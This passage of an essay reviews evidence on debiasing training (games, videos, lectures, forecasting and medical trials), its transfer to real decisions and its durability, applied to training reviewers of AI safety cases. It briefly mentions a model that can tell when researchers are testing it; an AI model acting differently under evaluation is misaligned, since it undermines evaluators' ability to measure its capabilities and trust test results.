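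Videos are good at teaching people to recognise biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared the game *Missing* with the IARPA video. Viewers' scores on a test of recognising biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59, but the players ended up less biased. A company that judged its workshop by a quiz on definitions would therefore have picked the video, the less effective format.

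Games usually take longer than videos, but their advantage doesn't seem to come only from the extra time. MACBETH beat the video on confirmation bias even in its 30-minute version, and *Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction*, an experiment with another game, reports the same advantage when the game and the video both lasted 30 minutes.

The simplest format is a lecture. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 15-minute scripted lecture to analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. After a break, the group worked through a business case about whether to enter a car race despite a risk of engine failure, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The training took about 40 minutes. The 56 analysts who completed both tests were at least half of the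 country's national risk analysts, and 116 master's students took the same training.

Both groups showed less confirmation bias after training, on questions about national risks and on everyday ones. These analysts are probably the closest match to safety case reviewers in these experiments, because they also estimate the probability of rare disasters. But the study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions.

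Before and after the training, the analysts thought they were less biased than the average person, but the strength of this belief was unrelated to how biased they were. So if a company offered training only to reviewers who felt they needed it, it would be choosing them more or less at random.

The formats cover different parts of Fischhoff's list. Morewedge and colleagues classified *Missing* and the video themselves, and the other two rows of this table follow the same scheme.

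| Format | Warning | Direction of the bias | Feedback | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture with group case | Yes | Yes | Only through the case | No |
| 30-minute video | Yes | Yes | No | Advice only |
| MACBETH | Yes | Yes | Yes, from mentors | Mentors' advice during play |
| *Missing* | Yes | Yes | Yes, personal | Yes, with practice problems |

Yoon and colleagues propose a fifth strategy, watching someone else being trained. In one experiment, some participants followed another person's session of *The Final Secret* live on their own screens. Across their experiments, watching others train improved people's judgement more than practice without training did. In a workshop, one reviewer could work through a safety case while her colleagues watched her make mistakes and get feedback, which would need only one set of materials.

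### What 54 trials add up to

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) gives the broadest view of the evidence. It covers 54 randomised controlled trials with 10,941 students and 383 effect sizes. The review pooled 160 of those effects, from 41 studies, to test whether training makes people less likely to commit biases than a control group. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

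One way to picture this is to pick one trained and one untrained student at random and ask how likely the trained one is to do better. If scores follow a bell curve, the answer is

Φ(g / √2) = Φ(0.26 / 1.414) ≈ 57%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no effect at all, it would be 50%. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 54% and 61%. So if a company had two otherwise similar reviewers and gave a case to the one who had taken the workshop, it would do only slightly better than by tossing a coin.

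Even this may be an overestimate. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, which would inflate the average.

The average also combines methods that differed in effectiveness. In a blog post about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the researchers say that educational games outperformed lectures and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Michael Noetel, a member of the team, similarly says in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is. These comparisons are mostly between different trials, which may have differed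 in other ways too, but they agree with the experiments that compared games directly with videos.

Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, according to the blog post. Safety reviewers hardly ever find out whether they were right, but a workshop could provide some of that missing feedback by asking questions with known answers. Reviewers might estimate the scores of ten older models, giving a range for each that they are 90% sure contains the true score, and then count how many ranges were right. A reviewer who gets only six right has evidence that she is overconfident, which years of reviewing might never have given her. Still, the British social workers who practised judging their own confidence did not make more accurate forecasts, so better calibration may not lead to better conclusions.

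But the blog post calls confirmation bias "almost impossible to budge" through education, because students understood the idea and still kept looking for evidence that they were right.

### Can training reduce confirmation bias?

That verdict is hard to reconcile with results from the game *Missing*. Morewedge and colleagues found that players' confirmation bias scores fell by 28.5% (d = 1.09) after one session with the final version. That is about four times the average effect in the meta-analysis, even though confirmation bias is supposed to be the hardest bias to reduce.

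The two numbers measure slightly different things. The 0.26 is the difference between trained people and a control group, whereas the 1.09 is how much players improved on their own scores from an hour or so earlier. The game experiment had no untrained group, so players may have improved partly because they were taking a similar test for the second time. But people who watched the video also took the test twice, and they improved by only 0.38. Even if all of that came from repetition, the game's effect would be roughly 0.7, still much larger than 0.26.

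Practice with feedback probably explains some of the difference. The first version of *Missing* reduced confirmation bias by only 2.2%, although it already had the story, the expert films and the personal feedback. After the designers added the practice problems and four more scenes that provoke the bias, later players' confirmation bias fell by 28.5%. Many of the lessons in the meta-analysis may have been more like the first version. The comparison was not controlled, because the designers also made the game easier to use and each version had different players. But the fundamental attribution error fell by similar amounts in the first and final versions, 55.2% and 58.9%, so easier use alone is unlikely to explain the much larger reduction in confirmation bias.

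More practice does not fix every bias, however. The first version of the sequel reduced anchoring by 15.3%. After the designers added material on anchoring and replaced a practice example with a better one, the reduction rose only to 17.8%. Morewedge and colleagues found the sequel no better than a video at reducing anchoring. A reviewer who has read Heron's 12% may gain no more from an hour of play than from half an hour of watching.

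**The test may also have been too close to the training.** Players who have just learned how to test the honey theory then answer the same type of question about something else. Morewedge and colleagues tested six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game taught. Players improved about as much on the untaught forms (d = 0.79) as on the taught ones (d = 0.78), which is good evidence that they learned more than a few tricks. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because Morewedge and colleagues list Wason's 1968 card task as untaught, while Sellier and colleagues say the game teaches it. Either way, all six forms were tested with questionnaire problems.

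Gains on other tests are smaller. On the MACBETH scale, people chose which questions to ask in a given situation, and all the options were reasonable. One session of the MACBETH game raised the average score by little more than a point out of 28. *Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias*, an earlier experiment with 703 people, found that the game beat a video when it combined explicit teaching with repeated play, which a one-off workshop would not offer. MACBETH may teach less well than *Missing*, but the smaller gain could also be due to a harder test.

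Results from the sequel to *Missing* add to the suspicion. Its final version reduced the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how probable something is by how typical it looks, by 61.7%, more than any other bias in either game, even though Swaryandini and colleagues name it as another bias that seems difficult to overcome. Players had learned and practised applying formal rules, such as that two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. Someone who knows that rule can answer many similar test questions correctly, but there is no such rule for avoiding confirmation bias in a real review.

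**The choice of studies** matters too. Swaryandini and colleagues looked at students in educational settings and compared them with control groups. The trial with the national risk analysts could not have affected the average, because it had no control group and came out in November 2025, about three months after the University of Queensland announced the review's findings. The game results come from a competition in which IARPA kept the best performers and the Leidos team used its test results to decide what to change before the next round. Both practices are sensible ways to build a good game, but they tend to favour whatever does well on those tests.

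An outside team from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE ran its own trial of *Missing*, using a test that the game's designers had not written. Symborski and colleagues report in their 2014 paper that bias fell by 25% among 54 students and by 27% among 29 intelligence analysts, in both cases more than among people who watched a video. But these figures combine all three biases, so they don't show whether the game reduced each one. The first version of *Missing* reduced the three by a simple average of about 34%, yet it reduced confirmation bias by only 2.2%, compared with 55.2% and 44.9% for the other two.

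"Almost impossible to budge" is probably too pessimistic about training with plenty of practice and feedback, but about right for a lecture alone. The 28.5% figure is better treated as the most a single session might achieve on problems like those in the game. A trainer who wants to get near it with safety reviewers should keep the definitions short and spend most of the session on problems the reviewers can get wrong.

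## Whether training carries over to real decisions

A reviewer who gets practice problems right knows that they are about bias. Nothing tells her this when she reads a safety case, and page 12 of the Heron file looks nothing like a practice problem about a cake. As with considering the opposite, she first has to notice that something she learned is relevant. Psychologists have studied this step for decades and found that people are bad at it.

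### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they do damage only where they meet. People had first read a story with an analogous solution, in which a general captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. Those who got a hint to use the story tended to solve the problem, but only about a fifth did without the hint.

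Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) turned this difference into a measurement. People tried the tumour problem right after reading the stories, first without a hint and then with one. Success before the hint takes both noticing and applying, whereas success after it takes only applying. In a real review the two multiply:

chance of using a rule = chance of noticing that it applies × chance of applying it correctly once noticed

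Suppose a workshop raises the chance that reviewers use a rule once they notice it applies from 60% to 90%, but they still notice only 20% of the time. They would do much better on a quiz, because they would know which rule it covered. In real reviews where the rule applies, their use of it would rise from 12% to 18% of the time.

People are also less likely to notice that a lesson applies after a delay or in a new setting. In a later experiment with the tumour problem, a six-minute break and a change of setting eliminated transfer. But people who read two different stories with the same solution did transfer it without a hint. Transfer without a hint was also more common among people who had tried to solve the training problem before hearing the answer, even though almost all of their attempts failed. In the game *Missing*, players likewise make their mistakes before the lesson and meet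 the same bias in several kinds of problem.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue against looking for a single measure of how well training transfers, because a task can be far from the training along nine different dimensions and experiments mix them. For example, a task might cover a very different subject but come five minutes after the training, or cover a similar subject but come months later. A safety review is far from a workshop in several of these ways at once, and no experiment reproduces all of them.

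### A racing team on a cold morning

The best-known evidence for far transfer comes from the business school HEC Paris, which offered its graduate students a free session with *Missing*. All but two of 318 students volunteered, and each picked a session within a 20-day period. In one of their regular classes, they also had to solve a business case that wasn't on the syllabus. Different staff ran the class and the game, and nobody mentioned a connection. Sellier and colleagues compared students who happened to get the case after playing the game with those who got it before. They excluded 26 students who weren't certain that the case was new to them, leaving 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

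Each student decided alone whether to race in the car-racing exercise that the national risk analysts later worked through as a group. The potential winnings favour racing if an engine failure is unlikely. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no apparent pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that an engine is almost certain to fail in that morning's cold.

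Racing was the wrong choice, and 72.2% of the untrained students made it, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The gap is 13.4 percentage points, so the game changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight.

Sellier and colleagues first reported in their abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. The version the journal now displays gives 19%, which matches the raw figures (13.4 / 72.2 ≈ 0.19). Secondhand accounts of the study may still give 29%.

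A standard formula converts the result into an effect size. The odds ratio compares the odds of racing in the two groups, and its logarithm here is 0.60 in favour of training:

d ≈ 0.60 × √3 / π ≈ 0.33

That is less than a third of the 1.09 measured for the same game on puzzles like the ones in it. The two figures come from different study designs, but one would expect a large drop when people have to notice for themselves that their training is relevant.

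Sellier and colleagues found evidence that the game itself caused the difference between trained and untrained students, although students chose their own sessions and more careful people may have signed up for earlier ones. Trained students scored slightly higher on a three-question test of reflective thinking (2.44 against 2.18), but the game might have caused that too. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this score, grades and other differences. They also compared only students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, since these students had presumably signed up with similar enthusiasm. This should have shrunk the gap if selection explained it, but the gap grew to about 25 points.

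This is fairly reassuring about selection, but the game may have worked best on those who had just played it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between trained students who had played up to 11 days before the case, of whom 56.8% raced, and those who had played 43 to 52 days before, of whom 63.2% raced. The results for the most recent players can also be worked out from their percentages, which allows a finer split. The intervals in the table are approximate and based on the size of each group.

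| When students played the game | Students | Chose to race | Gap from untrained students | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the case, or never | 108 | 72% | – | – |
| Up to 3 days before | 50 | 48% | 24 points | 8 to 40 |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% | 10 points | −4 to 23 |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% | 9 points | −6 to 24 |

On these figures, more than half of the benefit disappeared within days and the rest remained. That pattern would matter a great deal to a team like Apollo's, which has to write its conclusions months after its first morning. But the split between the most recent players and all the others is post hoc, and the difference between the two groups falls just short of statistical significance, so it could easily be chance.

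People cite the last row as evidence that the training lasts. The best estimate after six or seven weeks is a gap of 9 points, but the data are consistent with both no remaining effect and an effect larger than the original 13 points. Researchers would need about 420 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points, and this group had 57. Sellier and colleagues report an interval of about −2 to 9 points for the difference between their two trained groups, which looks more precise, but groups of 125 and 57 people imply roughly −9 to 22.

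The 9-point gap is also mostly between students from different classes, who may have differed in other ways. The game sessions ran for only 20 days, so anyone who solved the case 43 days after playing did so long after the sessions had ended. The only untrained students in the same class that day would have been those who had missed their session.

Withdrawing from the race was the right answer, so the game could have made students look less biased just by making them more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but Sellier and colleagues still found an effect of training after adjusting for confidence, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A proper test would have needed a second case in which racing was the right choice. This matters for safety reviewers because they have to approve sound cases as well as reject bad ones.

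The students' written reasons are less encouraging than their choices. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, against 2.07) but hardly more arguments against it (1.23 against 1.08, a difference that may be due to chance). They also put no more emphasis on the temperature, which the right answer depends on. The game seems to have made them less inclined to argue for the tempting choice but no better at finding its flaws. A reviewer who responded the same way would write a less enthusiastic report on Heron but might not find any more defeaters.

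Even with these problems, the study is better evidence than another questionnaire would be, because the case looked nothing like the training game, came without a reminder of it, and had a correct answer. But it was still a classroom exercise, with no real engine at risk.

### Risk analysts learn about flooding

The national risk analysts have a job much more like a safety reviewer's, and a company could easily copy the 40-minute workshop they took. Heerma van Voss and colleagues recruited 71 analysts but could use the answers of only 56, partly because several had other work and missed one of the two tests.

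The analysts answered general puzzles, like the ones about the cake and the cards, and versions about national risks such as floods, nuclear safety and terrorism. Confirmation bias fell on both kinds of question, among the analysts and the master's students alike. So the training carried over to questions about the analysts' own field, and a workshop for safety reviewers might carry over to theirs too.

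The puzzle had a new subject but a familiar form, and because it was presented in a questionnaire, participants did not have to notice for themselves that the training applied. They also answered it straight after the training. An analyst who can pick the right card in a puzzle about flooding may still fail to look for contrary evidence when she estimates the probability of a real flood.

Half of the participants took the two sets of questions in reverse order, so an easier second test can't explain the gain. But the study had no untrained group, so practice at that type of question might still explain it.

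The measurements were also rough. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers to a scale's questions are with each other, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The two sets of questions on national risks scored 0.67 and 0.52. This much noise makes any one person's score nearly meaningless, so an employer shouldn't use a short test like this to decide which reviewers are biased. It doesn't create a false improvement in a group's average, though, and may even hide part of a real one. People's scores on the general puzzles only weakly predicted their scores on the risk puzzles (r = 0.19), but noise would weaken that correlation too.

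About 47% of the analysts and 10% of the students said they already knew about cognitive biases. Before the training, these participants showed no less confirmation bias than the others. Many safety researchers have read popular books on bias, and this result suggests they shouldn't count on this reading to protect them. But participants reported their own knowledge, and some who claimed it may have known very little.

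The analysts started out less biased than the students, even on puzzles unrelated to their work. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected an advantage only in the analysts' own field. Differences in age, education and previous knowledge of biases did not explain the gap. The job may teach people to test their hypotheses, or it may attract people who already do. The training helped both groups about equally, so experienced reviewers may also benefit from it.

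The workshop taught the analysts how to avoid confirmation bias, but it took place at the conference that concluded the country's national risk assessment. They had already finished the work that the bias could have distorted, and governments produce these assessments once every five years. It is not known whether their next one will be better.

### Forecasters with a score to beat

The strongest evidence that short training can improve judgements about the real world comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA had university teams compete to predict political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited members of the public and randomly assigned some of them to take a training module lasting no more than about an hour. Each year the forecasters then had about nine months to answer questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by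 a given date, and their answers could be checked against what happened.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in this version runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. If a forecaster gives probability p to what actually happens on a yes-or-no question, her score is

(1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

The two terms are the forecaster's errors on the outcome that happened and on the one that didn't. Trained forecasters had better scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10% to 12% in the first two and by 6% and 7% in the last two. In the second year, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39. Those averages are about what someone would score by always giving 59% and 56%, respectively, to the outcome that happens. The improvement is small on any one question, but relative to the differences between forecasters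 it is a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

Practice and feedback don't seem to explain the result, because trained and untrained forecasters could both see their scores and rankings and made about the same number of forecasts. Experience alone also had no visible benefit. In the second year, untrained people who had already spent a year forecasting averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers.

The training may have worked partly by getting people to revise their forecasts more often. In the third year, trained forecasters made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, against 1.9 for the others. According to the project's analysis, this habit accounted for some of the benefit in the first and third years, but not in the second and fourth. A reviewer who has to deliver one verdict by a deadline would have fewer chances to benefit in this way.

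The headline gains include people who returned and joined the training group again, which a one-off workshop would not offer. In the first year everyone was new, and the gain was 10% or 11% depending on the version of the module. Newcomers in the next three years gained 10%, 3% and 7%. None of those three results was statistically significant alone, but weighting them by group size gives an average d of about 0.28, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.47. That is close to the average of 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found for classroom training, although performance here was judged against real-world events.

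Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament year. This is much better evidence of a lasting benefit than the 57 business students provide, but the forecasters could more easily tell when to use their training because it covered the same task they went on to do. In the fourth year, those who explained their predictions also saw a row of check-boxes listing the principles they had learned, so that year's gain combines the effects of training and a reminder. The analysis also left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer, which would exaggerate the training's benefit if the module discouraged some weaker forecasters from continuing.

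The module's content may matter more than its length. It mentioned common biases but mostly taught tools for estimating probabilities, such as averaging independent estimates and updating in proportion to new evidence. When trained forecasters recorded which principle they had used, forecasts explained using comparison classes (asking how often similar things have happened before) tended to be the most accurate. Political knowledge, such as understanding who holds power, was not associated with better accuracy. Forecasters chose their own principles, so this is only a correlation, and comparison classes may suit easier questions.

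For Heron, a comparison class might be earlier models that scored under 15% on their first hacking test. An evaluator with good records could count how many of them passed 40% after experts had improved the prompts and tools. A reviewer could then adjust from that figure instead of from the 12%. This would give her a rough idea of where her estimate should be, which a warning about anchoring does not.

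Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams and tracking (putting the best forecasters together) improved forecasts in the first two tournaments, as training did.

### Doctors who stop at the first diagnosis

The most direct tests of bias training on professional judgement come from medicine, and several have had disappointing results. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases. One was search satisficing, which is failing to look for a second diagnosis after finding one. The other was availability bias, which here meant choosing a common diagnosis that comes easily to mind over the correct but rarer one.

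The seminar included much of what trainers recommend. Students learned to monitor their own thinking, practised on cases, got feedback and discussed how the same bias could appear in other settings. More than three weeks later, they took a computer-based exam at the end of their emergency medicine rotation. Six of its 48 questions tested the two biases. One of the six showed a heart tracing with signs of both a heart attack and an irregular rhythm.

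Of the 145 trained students, 52% looked for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the 46 untrained students. When the correct diagnosis was a rare one, 45% of each group found it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The exam also had two cases with no second problem to find, a check the racing study lacked. In these, 64% of trained and 77% of untrained students reported a second problem that didn't exist. So the training at least didn't increase false reports, but both groups named a second diagnosis about as often when there wasn't one as when there was.

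A safety reviewer can make both mistakes. She may notice that the testers gave Heron only one attempt at each task, feel that she has done her job, and never ask whether all the tasks had known solutions. Telling her to keep looking would help only if she can recognise the second flaw and tell it from a harmless oddity.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Sherbino and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, so they could easily have missed a 13-point difference like the one among the business students. They also gave the seminar to the first eight groups of students to come through the department and not to the next three, rather than randomising. They suggest that beginners may gain little from such training because beginners already reason slowly and deliberately, and that experts might gain more.

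Noticing when to apply the training is probably not the only obstacle to using it in real decisions. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), clinicians used a debiasing tool while they worked on cases designed to mislead them, so they did not have to rely on memory. The tool had no measurable overall effect, according to a review by the Australian hospital network Monash Health (2019).

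Other trials had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them. They then made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. The trial focused on one difficult diagnosis, whereas Sherbino's students had to apply a general lesson to broken hands and heart tracings.

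Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 17 studies, some of which tested checklists instead of training. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and the other four measured something else. Weak methods don't seem to explain the successes, since five of the seven studies rated as good were successful, compared with one of the four rated as poor. But only 30 of the 1,530 participants were fully qualified senior doctors. No study measured decisions about real patients, and none followed participants for long. If medical researchers have not shown that bias training improves real decisions, even with thousands of doctors, many patients and eventual answers to most of their questions, it will be harder to show in AI safety case review, which has few reviewers and hardly any known outcomes.

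### Knowing the biases or knowing the subject

In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman and colleagues (2016) argue that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, but that helping them reorganise what they know about diseases has small but consistent benefits. Norman also worked on Sherbino's trial, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it.

The best evidence for their view is an experiment by Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), reported in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. The researchers gave 91 junior doctors at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals a two-hour exercise on diseases that look alike. Half worked on causes of chronic diarrhoea and half on causes of jaundice. For each written case, the doctors gave a diagnosis, then listed the findings for it, the findings against it and any expected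 findings that were missing. They did the same for the alternatives. Finally, they picked out the discriminating features, findings that point strongly to only one of the diagnoses, and compared their lists with one by experts.

A week later, the doctors took part in what they thought were two separate studies. In the first, they read several cases with a diagnosis attached, including one of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis that was meant to mislead them later. In the second, they diagnosed six new cases, three of which resembled that disease but were something else.

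On the cases that resembled the trap, doctors who had studied that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 for accuracy, and doctors who had studied the other group of diseases scored 0.24. On cases without a trap, they did about equally well (0.36 and 0.41, a difference that may be chance). So the exercise seems to have protected doctors from being misled without making them better at diagnosis in general.

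This result is especially relevant to debiasing workshops because the doctors in the comparison group had also practiced considering the opposite. They spent two hours looking for evidence against their first diagnosis and considering alternatives, but with other diseases. If the exercise had mainly taught a general habit of doubt, both groups should have resisted the bias equally well. Knowledge of the particular diseases made the difference. The experiment can't show that the general habit was worthless, because every group did some version of the exercise.

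Teaching reviewers specific signs to look for may avoid the problem of having to remember a general rule about bias in a situation that doesn't mention bias. A doctor who knows that a certain finding separates two diseases is reminded of the distinction when she sees that finding in a patient. Similarly, a safety reviewer who knows exactly what a badly run test looks like could notice the signs when she reads the records.

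Two other experiments with junior doctors support this. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, doctors who knew more of the features that distinguish one disease from another showed the bias in an average of 0.35 of four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who knew fewer. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, tested anchoring on 68 doctors by adding a striking but misleading detail early in a case. The detail made the doctors slower and less confident, as if they sensed something was wrong. The more knowledgeable doctors resisted it better, although they took no longer than the others. Advice to slow down and think harder may therefore do little for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. But neither experiment assigned knowledge at random,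 and the doctors who knew more may also have been better in other ways.

The Brazilian trial also calls for caution. It tested people after only one week, on new cases of diseases they had studied, so it barely tests far transfer. Mamede and colleagues doubt that the effect of a single two-hour exercise would last amid everything else a doctor experiences, and expect that people would need several. The bias is also hard to produce reliably. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an attempt to set the same kind of trap at several hospitals, but too few doctors fell for it to reproduce the effect. Tung and Melchiorre point out that some programmes that taught reasoning rather than facts have also had positive results.

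Nobody seems to have run the two kinds of training against each other in one trial. Still, if a company has only two hours, the medical evidence gives it some reason to spend most of them on how tests of AI models go wrong. Reviewers could do the Brazilian exercise with two explanations of Heron's 12% that look alike from a distance. An answer sheet might begin like this:

| What the reviewer checks | If Heron lacks the ability | If the test failed to bring it out |
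|---|---|---|
| Score with many attempts at each task | Stays near 12% | Climbs well above 12% |
| Records of failed attempts | Heron pursues wrong ideas | Heron has the right idea, then a tool breaks or time runs out |
| A model known to be dangerous, tested in the same way | Scores high | Also scores low |

These rows are guesses about what separates the two explanations. Experts who have seen many tests succeed and fail would need to write a real answer sheet. That is harder than writing one in medicine, where doctors usually find out eventually what was wrong with a patient.

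This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. Jaundice looks much as it did ten years ago, but the signs of a badly run test in 2024 may not be the ones that matter for a model that can tell when researchers are testing it. Trainers would have to rewrite the exercise every few months, and a reviewer who had learned last year's signs too well could anchor on them.

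## How long the gains last and what repetition adds

Even a lesson that stays up to date is no use if the reviewer has forgotten it by the time she needs it. To measure forgetting, researchers have to compare trained people with untrained ones twice, first just after the training and again weeks or months later. The retained share is how much of the first gap remains at the second test:

retained share = gap at follow-up / gap just after training

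Without an untrained comparison group, a study can overstate how much of the gain lasts. Suppose a bias test gives scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and everyone starts at 50. Trained reviewers score 30 just after a workshop and 36 two months later, so they seem to have kept 14 of the 20 points they gained, or 70%. But if untrained colleagues who took the same tests scored 49 and then 45, perhaps because they had got used to this kind of question, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 19 points to 9, and only 47% of the workshop's effect remains.

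People sometimes improve without training. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which participants who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it. Clegg and colleagues tested 20 people twice, with only some maths problems in between, and found no improvement, but that doesn't rule out a change over two months. Most of the studies below compared different kinds of training and had no untrained group, so they may make the gains look more durable than they are.

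### The shape of forgetting

If a good study found a retained share of 60% after eight weeks, a company would still not know what to expect at other times, because very different patterns of forgetting fit that result. In this table, t is the number of weeks since the training.

| Pattern of forgetting | Formula | 8 weeks | 17 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount goes every week | 1 − 0.05t | 60% | 15% | 0% |
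| The same proportion goes every week | 0.6^(t/8) | 60% | 34% | 4% |
| Forgetting slows down over time | (1 + t)^−0.23 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| An early drop, then no more loss | none | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Apollo's team will reach week 17 at about the end of its stay at OpenAI. By then its members would have lost nearly all their gains under the first pattern and nothing further under the last. To tell the patterns apart, researchers would have to test people at least once more. *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, which reports three experiments with the game MACBETH, similarly argues for measuring at more than two times. Its analyses use three measurements, but one was taken before the training, so only two fall on the forgetting curve.

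### Two or three months after one session

The fullest figures for a single session come from Morewedge and colleagues, who recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh to test the game *Missing* and 269 to test its sequel. About two-thirds of the participants played a game and the rest watched a video about the same biases. In the first experiment, 243 people finished the laboratory session and 196 of them took an online test eight weeks later. In the second, 238 finished the session and 192 took the online test after twelve weeks. In each experiment, nearly a fifth of those who finished the session didn't take the later test, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

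In the first experiment, the reduction in bias went from 46.25% immediately after training to 34.76% two or three months later for the game, and from 18.60% to 20.10% for the video. In the second, it went from 31.94% to 23.57% for the game and from 25.70% to 19.20% for the video. The paper's summary gives the lower result of the two experiments at each point: immediate reductions of at least 31.94% for the games and 18.60% for the videos, and later reductions of at least 23.57% and 19.20%. The summary's two video figures come from different experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure change over time.

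By this measure, about three-quarters of each game's average effect remained, but results differed greatly between biases. The effect sizes (d) below compare people's scores with their own scores before training. Projection is the assumption that other people think and feel as one does.

| Bias | Weeks to follow-up | Game, just after | Game, later | Video, just after | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
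| Bias blind spot | 8 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 8 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 8 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 12 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 12 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 12 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Confirmation bias, probably the most important of these biases for a safety reviewer, returned more than most. The game's effect on it fell by almost half in eight weeks. The game still reduced it more than the video did, but by a much smaller margin than before.

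The gains on anchoring look far more durable. However, the anchoring test was unreliable (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.52 and 0.62), and Korteling and colleagues call the anchoring results meaningless for that reason. That seems too harsh, since noise alone would not improve a group's average, but it is hard to know what has lasted with such an unreliable test.

Oddly, the gains on confirmation bias seemed to last better for the forms players had not been taught. Players at first improved equally on the taught and untaught forms, but eight weeks later the effect had dropped from 0.78 to 0.24 on the taught forms and only from 0.79 to 0.65 on the untaught ones. This difference is too uncertain to rely on, because it was not significant at follow-up once Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for players' starting scores. If the difference is real, players may have forgotten the specific procedures,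 such as changing one ingredient at a time, and kept a more general caution.

Knowledge of the biases faded faster than the improvement in judgement. In the first experiment, scores on the test of recognising biases fell from 69 to 51 out of 100 for the video's viewers and from 59 to 48 for the players, so the video's lead shrank from 10 points to 3. The three MACBETH experiments in *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame* had a similar result. In the first of these, players' average score for identifying the bias blind spot rose from 1.04 to 1.45 out of 3 and fell back to 1.16 after eight weeks, although they still rated themselves as less exceptional than they had before the game. A company that asked its reviewers to name the biases two months after a workshop might wrongly conclude that the workshop had failed.

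The self-ratings could have changed for reasons other than the training. By then, players had answered several similar questions about whether they were less biased than other people, and some may have learned that a modest answer was expected. There was no untrained group to check this. Clegg and colleagues found that people who watched a video showed no drop in the bias blind spot that day but a small one eight weeks later. The video alone seems unlikely to have caused an improvement that appeared only after two months.

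### The sceptics' case

Korteling and colleagues looked for every experiment that tested people at least two weeks after debiasing training or measured its transfer to real behaviour in a different setting. Of the 52 articles they started with, they kept 12, which reported 17 experiments. All 12 measured retention, none for longer than twelve weeks, and only one also tested such transfer. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that the training substantially improves real-life decisions, and called for studies that follow people for at least a year.

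The evidence is even thinner than a count of 12 articles suggests, because they are closer to a handful of independent tests. Eleven are about games or videos and mostly cover the same six biases, which IARPA had picked for their importance to intelligence analysis. Several report on the same few games, sometimes with the same test questions.

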